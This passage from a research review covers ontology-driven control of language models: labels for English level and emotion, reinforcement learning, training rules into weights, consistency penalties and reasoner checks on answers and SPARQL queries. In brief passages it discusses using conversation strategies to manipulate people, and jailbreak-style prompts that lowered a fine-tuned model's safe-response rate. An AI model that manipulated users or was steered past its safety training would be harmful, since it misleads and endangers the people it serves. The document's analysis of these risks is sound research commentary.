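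Occasional misses might be acceptable when a hospital chatbot explains Ann's prescription to her in simple English, since she could ask again. But labels with this success rate are too unreliable for a rule such as the one against giving her amoxicillin.

### How much of the failure is due to the classifier?

Gendron and colleagues attribute the misses partly to classifier errors. The decision tree agrees with expert labels 66% of the time, and most of its errors are off by one level. Even if experts judged all of a model's answers to be at the correct level, the tree would accept only about 66% of them. The best model reached 26%, so classifier errors of this size cannot explain most of the misses.

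The excuse is even weaker because the same rules labeled the training data and scored the output. The models only had to reproduce the tree's definition of A1, not match the experts. A model that learned this definition perfectly would score 100% even if the tree's rules were nonsense, so a high score would not prove that learners found the text easier.

The tree could also make the task harder. It was trained on news articles, and the 66% was measured on them, but these experiments use it to classify single sentences and short replies. In a ten-word sentence, one extra syllable raises the grade by 1.18. The band from 11.36 to 13.10 is only 1.74 wide, so replacing one short word with a longer one can move a sentence out of it. Labels this sensitive to syllable count are partly noise, and a model has trouble learning them or writing text that matches them.

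The 10,004 sentences came from a collection that already had better labels from human annotators, but the researchers relabeled them with the tree. Human labels are not very consistent either. In the 2025 paper, Gendron and colleagues calculate that two annotators chose the same level for only 41% of these sentences. They call the tree's 66% promising by comparison, but the two figures come from different kinds of text.

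The polarity classifiers look stronger, with accuracies of 94% for emotional load and 75% for polarity. But the load classifier was trained on two collections of mostly neutral text and two of emotional text, so it may partly have learned to recognize which collection a text came from, for example by the style of social media posts, instead of whether it was emotional.

In the paper's sample conversation about whether social media are suitable for children, the detected profile matched the requested one in the agent's first reply but not in the next three. When the strategy called for an emotional, positive reply, the agent largely repeated its earlier warning that many platforms are unsuitable.

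Human readers could settle whether the models or the classifiers were at fault. The researchers agree that human perception should be the final measure, but this first study had no human evaluation.

### Rewarding compliance directly

Fine-tuning on wrapped text trains a model to imitate examples but doesn't check whether the model's own answers have the right level. The researchers therefore proposed reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and is rewarded for each one that fits its label. They warned that an all-or-nothing reward might make training unstable.

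Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026), in *Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice*, carried out this plan with an agent that plays a recruiter. An interview has five phases: small talk, the candidate's background, a technical discussion, a debate on a controversial topic, and a conclusion. The ontology now sets the level of English, the emotional load and the polarity of each reply. One of its axioms is

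MaxB_UserUtterance ⊓ PhaseTwoUtterance ⊑ ∃nextCharacteristic.{A2}

The class MaxB_UserUtterance contains messages from users whose highest level in their last three turns was B. In phase two, the agent's next reply to such a message should be at A2. Because the class covers only three turns, the level can now fall again.

The researchers trained the models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The model receives a random question with random labels and writes a group of answers. The classifiers score how well each answer fits the labels, and training makes the better answers in the group more likely. This method needs no labeled examples. They report that ordinary fine-tuning on several labels at once often made the models forget other abilities.

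| | Level, accuracy | Level, mean error | Load, accuracy | Polarity, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.92 → 1.31 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.42 → 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.18 → 0.21 | 1.77 → 1.64 | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.46 → 0.57 |
| Random choice | 0.17 | 1.94 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Both models did somewhat better on levels than after training on wrapped text, when Llama 3.1 scored 0.23 and Qwen scored 0.20. Polarity improved most, but neither model learned to control emotional load.

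These figures measure each label separately, but a reply must match all three to comply with the ontology. If Llama's success on each label were independent of the others, about 9% of its replies would match all three (0.29 × 0.51 × 0.62). *Bridging Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Text Generation*, an abstract on Gendron's website, reports that reinforcement learning significantly improved control of one aspect at a time and that controlling several is much harder.

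### When people judge the replies

The job-interview study also includes the project's first human evaluation. Three people with a background in computer science played candidates in 12-turn interviews with Llama 3.1, before and after training. They then marked the emotional load and polarity of the agent's replies without seeing which labels the ontology had requested. The table shows how often each judge's label matched the requested one:

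| Who judged the replies | Load, before → after | Polarity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.24 → 0.18 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Evaluator 1 | 0.74 → 0.67 | 0.27 → 0.30 |
| Evaluator 2 | 0.85 → 0.64 | 0.32 → 0.45 |
| Evaluator 3 | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.35 → 0.33 |

On emotional load, the classifier and the human evaluators disagree sharply. Since there are only two possible answers, these figures imply that the classifier agreed with any one evaluator on at most 54% of the trained model's replies, although it had scored 94% on its own test data. Gendron and colleagues suggest that the polite or encouraging phrases at the start of most replies lead it to misclassify the whole reply as emotional and positive. In one closing summary, the ontology specified B1 (unemotional and neutral), but the classifiers assigned C1 (emotional and positive).

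The evaluators' higher scores for load do not show that the label worked, because two of the three evaluators saw better compliance before training than after it. The more likely explanation is that the ontology mostly required unemotional replies, and a recruiter's ordinary tone sounds unemotional to people.

Human evaluators also judged that the model matched the requested polarity only about one time in three, the rate expected by chance, so classifier errors do not explain the low polarity scores.

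Nobody judged the level of English. The researchers considered human judgment unnecessary because the ontology infers the level formally, without subjective interpretation. That argument is weak, since a formal rule can be applied without error and still measure difficulty poorly.

The researchers report that the agent followed the five phases reliably. Each phase came with a plain-English instruction, such as to discuss a technical topic, and the model had learned to follow such instructions before this project. The researchers consider three evaluators too few and plan a larger study with outside participants.

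### Better results with longer texts and numerical targets

Malik, Mayhew and colleagues (2024) controlled the difficulty of English more successfully without an ontology. In *From Tarzan to Tolkien*, they asked models to write short stories at a given CEFR level. A program scored each story on a continuous scale from 1 (A1) to 6 (C2), and they measured the squared distance between the score and the target.

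| Model and method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked for the level by name | 0.57 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 1.53 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on stories by GPT-4 | 0.81 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 0.39 |
| The same, best of three attempts | 0.15 |

An error of 0.39 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6 levels, compared with 1.22 for Gendron and colleagues' best model. The tests are not equivalent, because a story of several paragraphs gives much steadier measurements than a short reply. Reinforcement learning helped in both projects, but Malik and colleagues found it very unstable. After too much training, the model produced repeated sequences or meaningless characters.

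The method in the last row needs no extra training. The model writes three stories, and the scoring program keeps the one closest to the target. The same program also measures the error, so this selection has to improve the result. But Malik and colleagues did check the program against people, by asking 13 volunteers which of two stories was harder. The volunteers agreed with the program's ranking more often when its scores were further apart, and they couldn't notice differences of less than about half a level.

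GPT-4 did well when simply asked for a level by name, and current models are far more capable. Training a model to obey labels is therefore mainly useful for small, cheap models, the only kind Gendron and colleagues tested.

The labels may be part of the problem. In *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the two models used in the job-interview study, for English lessons. A larger model wrote six versions of each reply, one per CEFR level. The researchers trained one set of models on the levels and another on 11 measured features of each reply, such as length, Flesch-Kincaid grade and share of simple words.

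An index combined the features into a difficulty score from 0 to 1. On 100 sample utterances, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the combined judgment of three experts. With level labels, Qwen's replies averaged 0.210 for A1 and 0.218 for A2, so the two labels had almost the same effect. Across all levels, difficulty ranged only from 0.21 to 0.68. With numerical targets and a further round of training on preferred and rejected answers, the range widened to 0.07 to 0.88, and replies to the same request varied about half as much.

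The index consists of the same features that the model received as targets, which favors the numerical method, but the experts' judgments suggest that the index measures real difficulty. The method also has a drawback at the easiest setting, because some tasks need longer sentences. Only 87% of Qwen's replies at that setting were natural and completed the task in the lesson, compared with 96% or more at most harder settings.

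This result suggests a change to the ontology method of Gendron and colleagues, who define classes by numerical ranges but give the model only the class name. Researchers could instead put the range in the prompt, for example a grade between 11.36 and 13.10, and train the model to meet it. None of these studies tried that with an ontology.

### The risk of manipulation

Gendron and colleagues warn that conversation strategies could be used to manipulate people, for example to instill political opinions or run phone scams. Their own debate strategy has the agent oppose a positive statement whether or not it is true, because the ontology contains rules about tone but none about facts. Someone who wanted to push an opinion would only have to replace the debate rules with rules for flattery and pressure, and the reasoner would apply them just as consistently.

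As a safeguard, they suggest training models to prefer acceptable answers over harmful ones. This could help when the model's supplier does the training and controls access. It would do little against someone who fine-tunes an open model, as these researchers did, because that person chooses which answers to reward.

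## Experiments that train models on the content of an ontology

A control label gives the model a conclusion but leaves the rules outside the model. Researchers have also tried to train the rules into the model's weights, so that the prompt doesn't have to contain them. This training often improved answers about the ontology's subject, and with one method a model applied simple rules to animals that were not in the training data. But the models were small, most tests asked for very short answers, and rules are hard to change once they are in the weights.

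### Three kinds of training

The simplest method is to turn the ontology into text and fine-tune the model on it. A program might rewrite "Amoxicillin ⊑ Penicillin" as the question "What kind of antibiotic is amoxicillin?" with the answer "A penicillin". But this training does not force the model to draw consequences from the answer, such as that a patient allergic to penicillin should not have amoxicillin.

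A reasoner can derive the logical consequences of an ontology before training, and the training text can then include them. The model doesn't have to derive a conclusion that the text already covers.

Another method measures the probability the model assigns to "yes" on yes-or-no questions during training, and penalizes combinations of answers that break a rule.

### A family ontology on a personal device

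In *Ontology-Guided On-Device Conversational Knowledge Capture with Large Language Models* (2024), Çöplü, Bendiken and colleagues argued that a full ontology of someone's personal life would not fit in the prompt of a model that runs on a phone, and that reading it before every reply would be slow. They instead fine-tuned a 4.26-gigabyte version of Mistral 7B to record facts from a user's messages as triples without sending private data to a server.

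The experiment used 12 concepts from the ontology, all about close family, such as "person", "mother" and "sibling". The training data were 145 handwritten messages with the correct triples and 32 unrelated messages from which the model should record nothing. The test used 100 messages about the family in the television series *The Waltons*.

When Mistral was trained on messages about brothers but not sisters, it did much worse at recording sisters. It did very well when the training included examples of both. The ontology defines both relations as kinds of sibling that differ only in the person's sex, and Mistral could surely define "sister" already. The training therefore taught it to write particular triples, not the axiom that connects them. Similarly, examples of fathers with daughters and mothers with sons did not fully prepare the model for fathers with sons.

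If every relation needs its own examples, a large ontology such as the medical SNOMED CT, with 367,978 concepts, would need more than four million messages at about 12 per concept. Another model could write them, but someone would have to check their quality. Çöplü and colleagues report no comparison with a prompt that contains the family ontology, which is small enough to fit, so it is unclear how much accuracy their method gains or loses relative to that prompt.

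### OntoTune: training a model on its own answers

Liu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *OntoTune*, avoided handwritten examples. They had Llama 3 8B write answers with SNOMED CT's information in the prompt, then trained it to write the same answers without that information:

1. Software takes a concept and collects its definition, superclasses and synonyms. SNOMED CT defines only 8,275 of its concepts in words, so the model writes the missing definitions.
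2. The model receives three requests about the concept: to write a summary card, to define it and compare it with related terms, and to describe current research. It answers each request twice, with and without the ontology information.
3. A program compares the two answers by adding up three measures of similar meaning and wording. For each kind of request, it keeps the 100,000 pairs that differ most.
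4. The researchers fine-tune the model with LoRA to produce the ontology-guided answer from the request alone.

If x is the request, o the ontology information, θ the old weights and θ′ the new ones, the goal is

f_θ′(x) = f_θ(x, o)

They also tried training on preferences between the two answers, but the plain fine-tuning in step 4 worked best overall.

The researchers call the selected pairs "inconsistent", meaning only that the two texts differ. No reasoner checks them for contradictions, and the ontology-guided answer can be worse. One published pair concerns *Seriphus politus*, a fish also called the queenfish. Without the ontology, the model replied that it could find no such organism. With the ontology, which places the fish in the drum family, it described a species of snail and then listed the fish family as its superclass. The selection favors such a pair because the two answers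 have little in common. A reasoner could detect the error if the ontology stated that no fish is a snail.

The main comparison was with a version of TaxoLLaMA, an earlier method that trains directly on the ontology's relations. The researchers trained it on 510,910 relations in a fixed format, in which the model sees a term and must list its superclasses or synonyms. One test asked for the superclasses of medical terms and scored each answer by the position of the correct superclass in the model's list. Another used six sets of medical questions, mostly from exams. The last column shows how often the models responded safely to harmful requests with added text designed to defeat their safety training.

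| | Superclasses (of 100) | Medical questions | The same, after training on such questions | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9 | 56.9% | 60.2% | 96.4% |
| Direct training on relations | 58.7 | 49.9% | 60.7% | 73.3% |
| OntoTune | 65.5 | 58.7% | 62.5% | 92.7% |

OntoTune did best on the superclass test, although a much simpler system from 2019 had already scored 64.5. On medical questions, OntoTune also beat three Llama 3 models that their developers had trained on large collections of medical text. The best of these three models scored 61.7%.

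The gain on medical questions is small and uneven. In the comparison after further training, OntoTune answered four more questions correctly on the three sets from the US medical licensing exam, which contain only 325 questions in total. The gain on MedMCQA, a set of 4,183 questions from Indian entrance exams, is more convincing. The score there rose from 53.9% to 60.4%. SNOMED CT does not contain the answers to such questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that its hierarchy helped the model organize what it already knew, but they did not test this explanation.

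OntoTune caused little forgetting. Scores on general knowledge fell by 0.49% on average, while direct training on relations lowered them far more. Direct training also cut the score on an Italian superclass test from 47.4 to 39.9, while OntoTune left it almost unchanged at 47.7. One reason may be that OntoTune's training text is close to what the model would write anyway. When DeepSeek V2.5, a stronger model, wrote the answers instead, the average score on medical questions was 61.2%, lower than when the model trained on its own answers.

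The exam questions are worded quite differently from the three training requests, so some of the benefit transferred. But the ontology information included only definitions, superclasses and synonyms, with no disjointness axioms or rules like Ann's. None of the tests measured how often an answer contradicted SNOMED CT, and none changed the ontology after training.

### Training on derived conclusions

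Baldazzi, Bellomarini and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Large Enterprise Language Models via Ontological Reasoning*, let a reasoner produce the content of the training text. Their example is a small trading system with three rules:

- If a trader places an order and the market is not closed, the system accepts the order.
- An accepted order gives the trader a position worth its size times the current price.
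- When the trader sells, the profit is the size times the new price, minus the original value.

The trader EGTech orders 0.3 units at a price of $124 and sells at $147. The reasoner derives that the system accepts the order, that the position is worth $37.20 and that the profit is $6.90. It treats the market as open because the data contain no closure, which is a closed-world reading. Software puts each step into English. GPT-3 writes question templates with placeholders that the software later fills in, so the company's data never reach GPT-3.

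The researchers trained one copy of T5-large, an older model, on the original facts and another on both those facts and the conclusions derived from them. When asked how traders get a position accepted, the first copy answered, "By placing an order". The second added the missing condition that the market must not be closed.

This was a demonstration with six sample questions and no scores. Most of the questions concerned EGTech's own trades, so the model could have answered them correctly from memory, and none tested a new trader or a changed rule. One answer suggests that the model had not fully learned the rules. When asked how EGTech could hold a position worth $3, it replied that the price was $10, which fits the size of 0.3 but contradicts the data.

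Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, measured the effect of training on such conclusions, though a language model derived them rather than a reasoner. They trained Llama 2 7B on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence". After ordinary fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 95.3% of questions in the same direction as the statement but only 2.2% of reversed questions, such as who Karen Lawrence's child is. When the model first wrote out implications of each statement and was trained on those too, its score on reversed questions rose to 48.3%, but its score on same-direction questions fell to 87.9%.

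Ontologies often state that one relation is the inverse of another, and a reasoner can then derive every reversed fact. Training on the reasoner's output should therefore cover questions about reversed facts more fully than training on a model's guesses, at least for the entities in the data.

### A penalty for breaking a rule

Suppose the rule is "if amoxicillin is a penicillin (A), then it is unsuitable for Ann (B)". The only forbidden combination is that A is true and B is false. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p_A for the first statement and p_B for the second, the penalty is

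penalty = −log(1 − p_A(1 − p_B))

If the two answers are independent, p_A(1 − p_B) is the probability of breaking the rule. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.2, it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the penalty is −log 0.28 ≈ 1.27, using natural logarithms. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty.

A model can satisfy the rule "A implies B" by accepting B, as intended, or by denying A. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) prevent the model from satisfying the rule by denying A when A is known to be true. They add known facts to the rule, so that it is satisfied only if both A and B are true, and the penalty becomes −log(p_A · p_B).

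| Model's probabilities | Penalty for the rule alone | Penalty when A is known to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.9, B 0.2 | 1.27 | 1.71 |
| A 0.9, B 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| A 0.1, B 0.2 | 0.08 | 3.91 |

In the last row, the model classifies amoxicillin as a non-penicillin. The rule alone hardly penalizes this, but adding the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin gives this case the largest penalty of the three.

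For a longer rule, the software adds up the probabilities of all combinations of answers that satisfy it. A rule about n statements has 2^n combinations, so a compiler first turns the rule into a compact formula, which takes milliseconds for the rules in these experiments. The method covers only rules about particular things, so Ann's rule, which applies to every allergic patient and every penicillin, would need a separate copy for each pair of patient and drug.

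The independence assumption is a weakness. A model could give A and B a probability of 0.5 each, but give zero probability to one being true without the other. It would never break the rule, but it would still receive a penalty of 0.29.

Developers often add the penalty to the ordinary training loss. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) describes giving the penalty a weight, γ, which sets how much the rules count. Calanzone and colleagues used the penalty alone.

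### Do trained rules hold for new things and new wordings?

Calanzone and colleagues trained a model on facts about seven entities, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer, and tested it on 85 others, mostly animals. The rules came from the same collection, so the test measured whether the model would apply familiar rules to new entities.

Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, obeyed 83% of the rules that applied to its answers before training with the penalty and 99% afterward. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts lowered the figure to 72%. About 90% of the facts were false, and the model trained this way learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. The penalty helps most when the training data includes few of the facts. When it included 75% of them, models trained with either method obeyed 98% of the rules.

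Tests with Llama 2 7B revealed a problem. The "reverse rule" column measures whether the model also reasons backward, from "not B" to "not A". The negation column measures how often it gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. All scores range from 0 to 1.

| Training | Facts | Rule | Reverse rule | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
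| Penalty for "A implies B" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Penalties for implication and negation | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The model trained only on implications scored almost perfectly on the facts but gave the same answer to nearly every statement and its negation. It seems to have learned to ignore the word "not". Adding a penalty for contradictory answers largely fixed this but lowered scores on facts and rules.

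Negation has long been hard for language models to learn from facts. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) reports that BERT, an early language model, generalized implications over several entities but reached only 20.5% precision on facts that required negation. The implication that a mammal is an animal holds for every mammal, but being a mammal does not determine whether an animal is fast or slow.

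A model can also score high on consistency by agreeing with everything. Calanzone and colleagues tested the same Llama models on EntailmentBank, a collection of true science statements linked by implications. The implication-only model scored 0.98, but it answered "yes" or "true" about 95% of the time. The model trained with both penalties scored about 0.68. The untrained model scored 0.87 on the shortest chains of implications and 0.63 on the longest, so training with both penalties helped only with longer chains.

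The evidence on inherited properties is better. After training on six broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", the model with both penalties judged properties of 432 subclasses. Its score for obeying implications rose from 0.41 to 0.80, but its score on the reverse rule fell from 0.84 to 0.59. The test resembles the step from "penicillin" to "amoxicillin", but it uses everyday knowledge that was probably in the model's earlier training data.

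The only rewording tested was a change in the words allowed in the answer, for example from "true" and "false" to "right" and "wrong". With both penalties, the average score stayed between 0.77 and 0.83, but the implication-only model's score on the reverse rule ranged from 0.07 to 0.96 depending on the answer words. The model wrote at most four tokens in these tests, and the experiments did not test whether it would follow the rules in a letter to Ann's family doctor.

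The trained models also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, where lower is better, rose from 52.3 to 62.2 with both penalties. The paper treats this increase as harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning raised perplexity much more, to 116.9.

A penalty for breaking rules adds little when a model already follows them. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested such a penalty on 18 prediction tasks that did not involve writing text. With correct rules, the average F1 score changed by at most 0.02, but the score on sudoku, where the unaided network broke the rules in almost 90% of cases, rose by 0.11 to 0.15.

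### Changing a rule after training

Suppose the hospital extends Ann's rule from penicillins to cephalosporins, a related group of antibiotics. If the rule is in the prompt, someone edits one sentence, and the model can use the new rule in its next reply. A fine-tuned model has no such sentence to edit, because training has spread the rule's effects over many weights, which also encode other knowledge.

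The developers would have to train the model on the new conclusions, which a reasoner can list, and do so drug by drug if the model does not generalize. Withdrawing a rule is harder, because the model must stop drawing only those conclusions that don't follow from the remaining axioms. The reasoner can identify them, but the model may keep giving an old answer when a question is worded differently from the new training examples. Nobody can read the weights to confirm that the old rule is gone, so the hospital would have to test many questions, including some on unrelated subjects that the update may have damaged.

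In a simpler case, Akyürek and colleagues taught Llama 2 7B new facts that contradicted what it had already learned, then tested it on the consequences of those facts. For example, a model taught that a country has a new prime minister should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse.

| Correct answers about consequences | 10 new facts | 100 new facts | 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
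| Fine-tuning on the facts | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Direct editing of weights (MEMIT) | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuning on facts and model-written implications | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |
| Looking the facts up in an external store | 15.3% | 12.1% | 11.4% |

Training the model on implications helped, but most of its answers were still wrong. Keeping the facts outside the model did not solve the problem either, because this old model had trouble combining the facts it looked up. Newer models use text they are given far better, as Pan and colleagues found when they added corrected definitions to prompts.

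Methods for editing weights have become better at leaving unrelated facts unchanged, but they still rarely update the facts that follow from an edit. *SUIT* (2025) reports that three methods, tested on 100 single edits, got only 19% to 26% of the logical consequences right. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to find the other facts an edit should change, and describes this kind of generalization as the hardest part of the problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) updates groups of related facts together, but states that updating a finite group cannot guarantee correct changes to facts outside it.

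These tests change single facts. Changing an axiom should be harder, since it can affect every member of a class. It therefore makes sense to train a model only on the stable parts of an ontology, such as which drugs are penicillins, and to keep hospital policy and patient records in the prompt. Even then, an outdated rule in the weights could interfere with its replacement in the prompt, because models tend to apply written rules less reliably when the rules contradict what they have learned.

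## Experiments that check answers against an ontology and ask for repairs

Checking finished answers against an ontology avoids leaving old rules in a model's weights. The rules stay in the ontology, where people can edit them, and a program applies the current version to every answer. For database queries, checking answers and asking for repairs raised accuracy considerably, but about one in five answers that passed the check was still wrong. There is much less evidence for ordinary prose, because a program must first translate the prose into logic.

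### The loop, step by step

In Ann's case, the workflow that Monti and colleagues proposed would run like this:

1. The prompt asks for a short answer that uses only terms from the ontology. The model replies, "Ann should take amoxicillin."
2. A program translates this into hasPrescriptionFor(ann, d1) and Amoxicillin(d1). It has to work out that "should take" corresponds to the relation hasPrescriptionFor, and it has to invent the name d1.
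3. A reasoner adds both statements to the ontology and Ann's record, and finds a contradiction.
4. A program looks for a minimal inconsistent set. One simple method is to remove the statements one at a time and rerun the reasoner. If the contradiction remains, the removed statement was irrelevant and stays out. If it disappears, the statement goes back in. Ann's chest infection drops out, and the five statements about her allergy and the drug remain.
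5. Another program puts the conflict into English, and the software sends it to the model as an objection that starts with "But".
6. The model answers again, perhaps with doxycycline. The reasoner finds no contradiction this time, so the software accepts the answer.

In the objection template that Monti and colleagues give, "But" introduces the negation of the whole conflicting set, which means only that the five statements can't all be true. A model could comply by denying that amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the prompt should also state which facts the model has to accept. Monti and colleagues mention this option.

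They also suggest offering the model a weaker claim. If "Ann should take amoxicillin" contradicts the record, a program could climb the class hierarchy to "Ann should take a penicillin", which still contradicts it, and then to "Ann should take a drug". That claim passes the check but is too vague to help her doctor.

This proposal included no experiments. A year later, in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning*, Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti (2025) described a prototype with a toy ontology about engines. They tested four sentences, such as "Battery causes failure of oil engine", and the reasoner flagged two. They simulated the corrected replies by hand, so the test does not show whether a language model can use the reasoner's feedback.

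Even the flags are hard to interpret. One published rule is that a battery causes failure in some electric engine. In OWL, this does not rule out that it also causes failure in an oil engine, so the sentence about the oil engine would contradict only a stronger rule, which the paper does not give.

### Why translation is the weak link

The prototype's translator is a simple classifier that matches each sentence to one of a fixed list of logical statements. This can work when the list covers every possible claim, as it does for a few engine parts. If a sentence is about anything else, the classifier still assigns it a statement from the list, so the reasoner checks a claim that the sentence doesn't contain.

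Real prose is much harder to translate. Ann's doctor might receive the advice "carry on with what worked last winter, unless the rash comes back", which names no drug and contains a condition. If the translator misses the claim, a dangerous answer can pass the check, and if it misreads the claim, the model may have to repair a correct answer.

One solution is to make the model write controlled English, a restricted form of the language designed so that software can translate it into logic. Monti and colleagues point to Attempto Controlled English, which existing software can convert to and from OWL. This makes translation much more reliable, but the model is then hardly writing free text.

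In *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions*, Feng, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write definitions for terms in the Disease Ontology and in Uberon, an anatomy ontology that covers many species. A model then extracted the relations that each definition implied, for example that one structure is part of another. Software checked that the ontology contained every relation and object, and a reasoner tested whether the newly defined class could have members. A definition that failed the first check went back to the model with the reasons, up to five times.

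| Definitions that failed the vocabulary check | First attempt | After retries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, new disease terms (2024) | 67.0% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new disease terms (2024) | 69.7% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, anatomy terms with strict rules | 52.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, anatomy terms with strict rules | 31.0% | 2.3% |

These are large improvements, but much of the gain may come from the extra attempts. If each of Qwen's attempts at an anatomy term had an independent 52.3% chance of failing, all six would fail for only 0.523⁶ ≈ 2.0% of terms, even without feedback. Real failures cluster on difficult terms, so plain retries would probably do worse. The main results don't compare feedback with plain retries. The definitions also came no closer to those written by experts. Qwen's ROUGE-L score on the anatomy terms was 24.6 out of 100 before the retries and 24.7 after them.

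Logical contradictions were rare. Each model wrote definitions for the 973 strictly constrained anatomy terms with and without fine-tuning, and 3,764 of these definitions passed the vocabulary check. The reasoner found contradictions in 55 of them, and repair reduced this number to 19. The low count may partly reflect poor translation, because the reasoner cannot detect a conflict that the extractor misses. Even the fine-tuned extractors recovered fewer than one in five of the relations that the ontology records for these terms, though some of the shortfall arose because the definitions were wrong or incomplete.

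Repairing contradictions also changed only the extracted relations, not the text. This makes some sense for people who maintain an ontology, since the relations are what they add to it. In Ann's case, the repair would correct the logical record of the letter, but the letter would still recommend amoxicillin.

Large ontologies can overwhelm a reasoner too. HermiT did not finish even with 400 gigabytes of memory, so Feng and colleagues used ELK, a faster reasoner for a smaller logic. That logic has no "only" and no general "not", so a hospital that used ELK would have to rewrite Ann's rule in an equivalent form:

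PenicillinAllergic ⊓ ∃hasPrescriptionFor.Penicillin ⊑ ⊥

In English, nothing is both a patient with a penicillin allergy and the holder of a prescription for a penicillin.

### Checking a query instead of a sentence

A SPARQL query consists of triples that use the ontology's own names, so a program can parse it unambiguously. The program can therefore report a misspelled relation as an error, whereas a translator of free text might silently treat it as something new. Allemang and Sequeda use this in their Ontology-based Query Check. Its main rules compare the classes in a query with the domains and ranges in the ontology. Two classes "fit" if they are the same or if one is a subclass of the other in the ontology.

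| Rule | The check flags a query if |
|---|---|
| Domain | the class of a relation's subject does not fit the relation's domain |
| Range | the class of a relation's object does not fit the relation's range |
| Double range | one variable is the object of two relations whose ranges do not fit each other |
| Undeclared property | the query uses a relation that the ontology does not contain |

The double-range rule works even when the query declares no classes. Suppose ?x stands for both the agent who sold a policy and the coverage detail that a claim is against. An agent is not a coverage detail, so the check flags the query.

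The reversed "sold by agent" query, in which the model put the agent where the policy belongs, shows the domain rule at work. In SPARQL, it might look like this:

```
SELECT ?policy WHERE {
  ?agent a :Agent .
  ?agent :soldByAgent ?policy .
}
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, and "a" means "is a". The last condition has the relation backward, as if the policy had sold the agent. The software looks up the domain of soldByAgent, which is Policy, and sees that the query declares ?agent to be an Agent. Neither class is a subclass of the other, so the software flags the query. The right repair is to swap the two variables in the last condition:

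```
  ?policy :soldByAgent ?agent .
```

The software then checks the new query. If the third repair also fails, the system answers "unknown".

The check depends on what the query declares. If the model had left out the line that makes ?agent an Agent, none of the four rules would have flagged the reversed relation, because the software does not interpret variable names. A bad repair can also pass the check. For example, the model could change ":Agent" to ":Policy" and leave the relation unchanged, which would satisfy the domain rule but return a list of agents instead of policies.

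*Symbolic Separation* (2026) describes a system for operational data that restricts repairs for a similar reason. The repair model may change which columns a query returns and how it groups them, but not the conditions, so a repair cannot change what the query searches for. This step therefore could not fix a reversed relation, which is part of the conditions.

### How much the query check improved accuracy

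Allemang and Sequeda tested the check on the 43 insurance questions from the earlier benchmark, in which GPT-4 had answered 54.2% correctly with a knowledge graph. With the check and up to three repairs, accuracy was 72.55%. The system answered "unknown" for about 8% and gave a wrong answer for 19.44%. The researchers' employer, data.world, sells the method as part of a product. A summary by data.world (2024) breaks the results down by type of question:

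| Questions | 2023 benchmark | First query, 2024 | After check and repair, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, few tables | 71.1% | 51.2% | 76.7% |
| With calculations, few tables | 66.9% | 69.8% | 75.1% |
| Simple, many tables | 35.7% | 17.2% | 76.3% |
| With calculations, many tables | about 39% | 28.2% | 60.6% |

GPT-4's first queries in 2024 were clearly less accurate than those in the 2023 benchmark, averaging 41.6% over the four groups compared with 54.2%. This simple average is a reasonable estimate of overall accuracy, because the same calculation for the repaired queries gives 72.2%, close to the official total. Accuracy therefore rose by about 31 percentage points within the 2024 experiment, not the 18 suggested by a comparison with the 2023 result. A change in the prompt or in GPT-4 itself could explain the lower initial accuracy.

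The gain was largest for simple questions that involve many tables, where a query must follow a long chain of relations. Rules about the query's conditions led to 70% of the repairs, and most of these concerned domains. Data.world also advertises a 4.2-fold improvement, but that figure compares the whole system with GPT-4 writing SQL, so it includes the benefit of the knowledge graph.

*SPARQL-LLM* (2025) describes a similar loop, usually with up to three repairs, that checks queries against a summary of which relations connect which classes in the data. It skips full reasoning to save time. In a rough comparison of the check with other kinds of help, the developers removed parts of the system one by one. Accuracy fell without the check, but it fell more without worked examples or information about classes.

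### Would a plain retry have worked as well?

The query check detects suspicious queries, explains the error to GPT-4 and gives it another attempt. The published results compare only the first query with the repaired one, so they do not show how much the explanation contributed. A fairer test would include a group in which GPT-4 received the original prompt again, without an explanation, whenever the check flagged a query.

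In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small models 378 programming tasks and up to eight retries whenever a program failed its tests. Some retries included the failed program and the test results, and others started again from only the original prompt.

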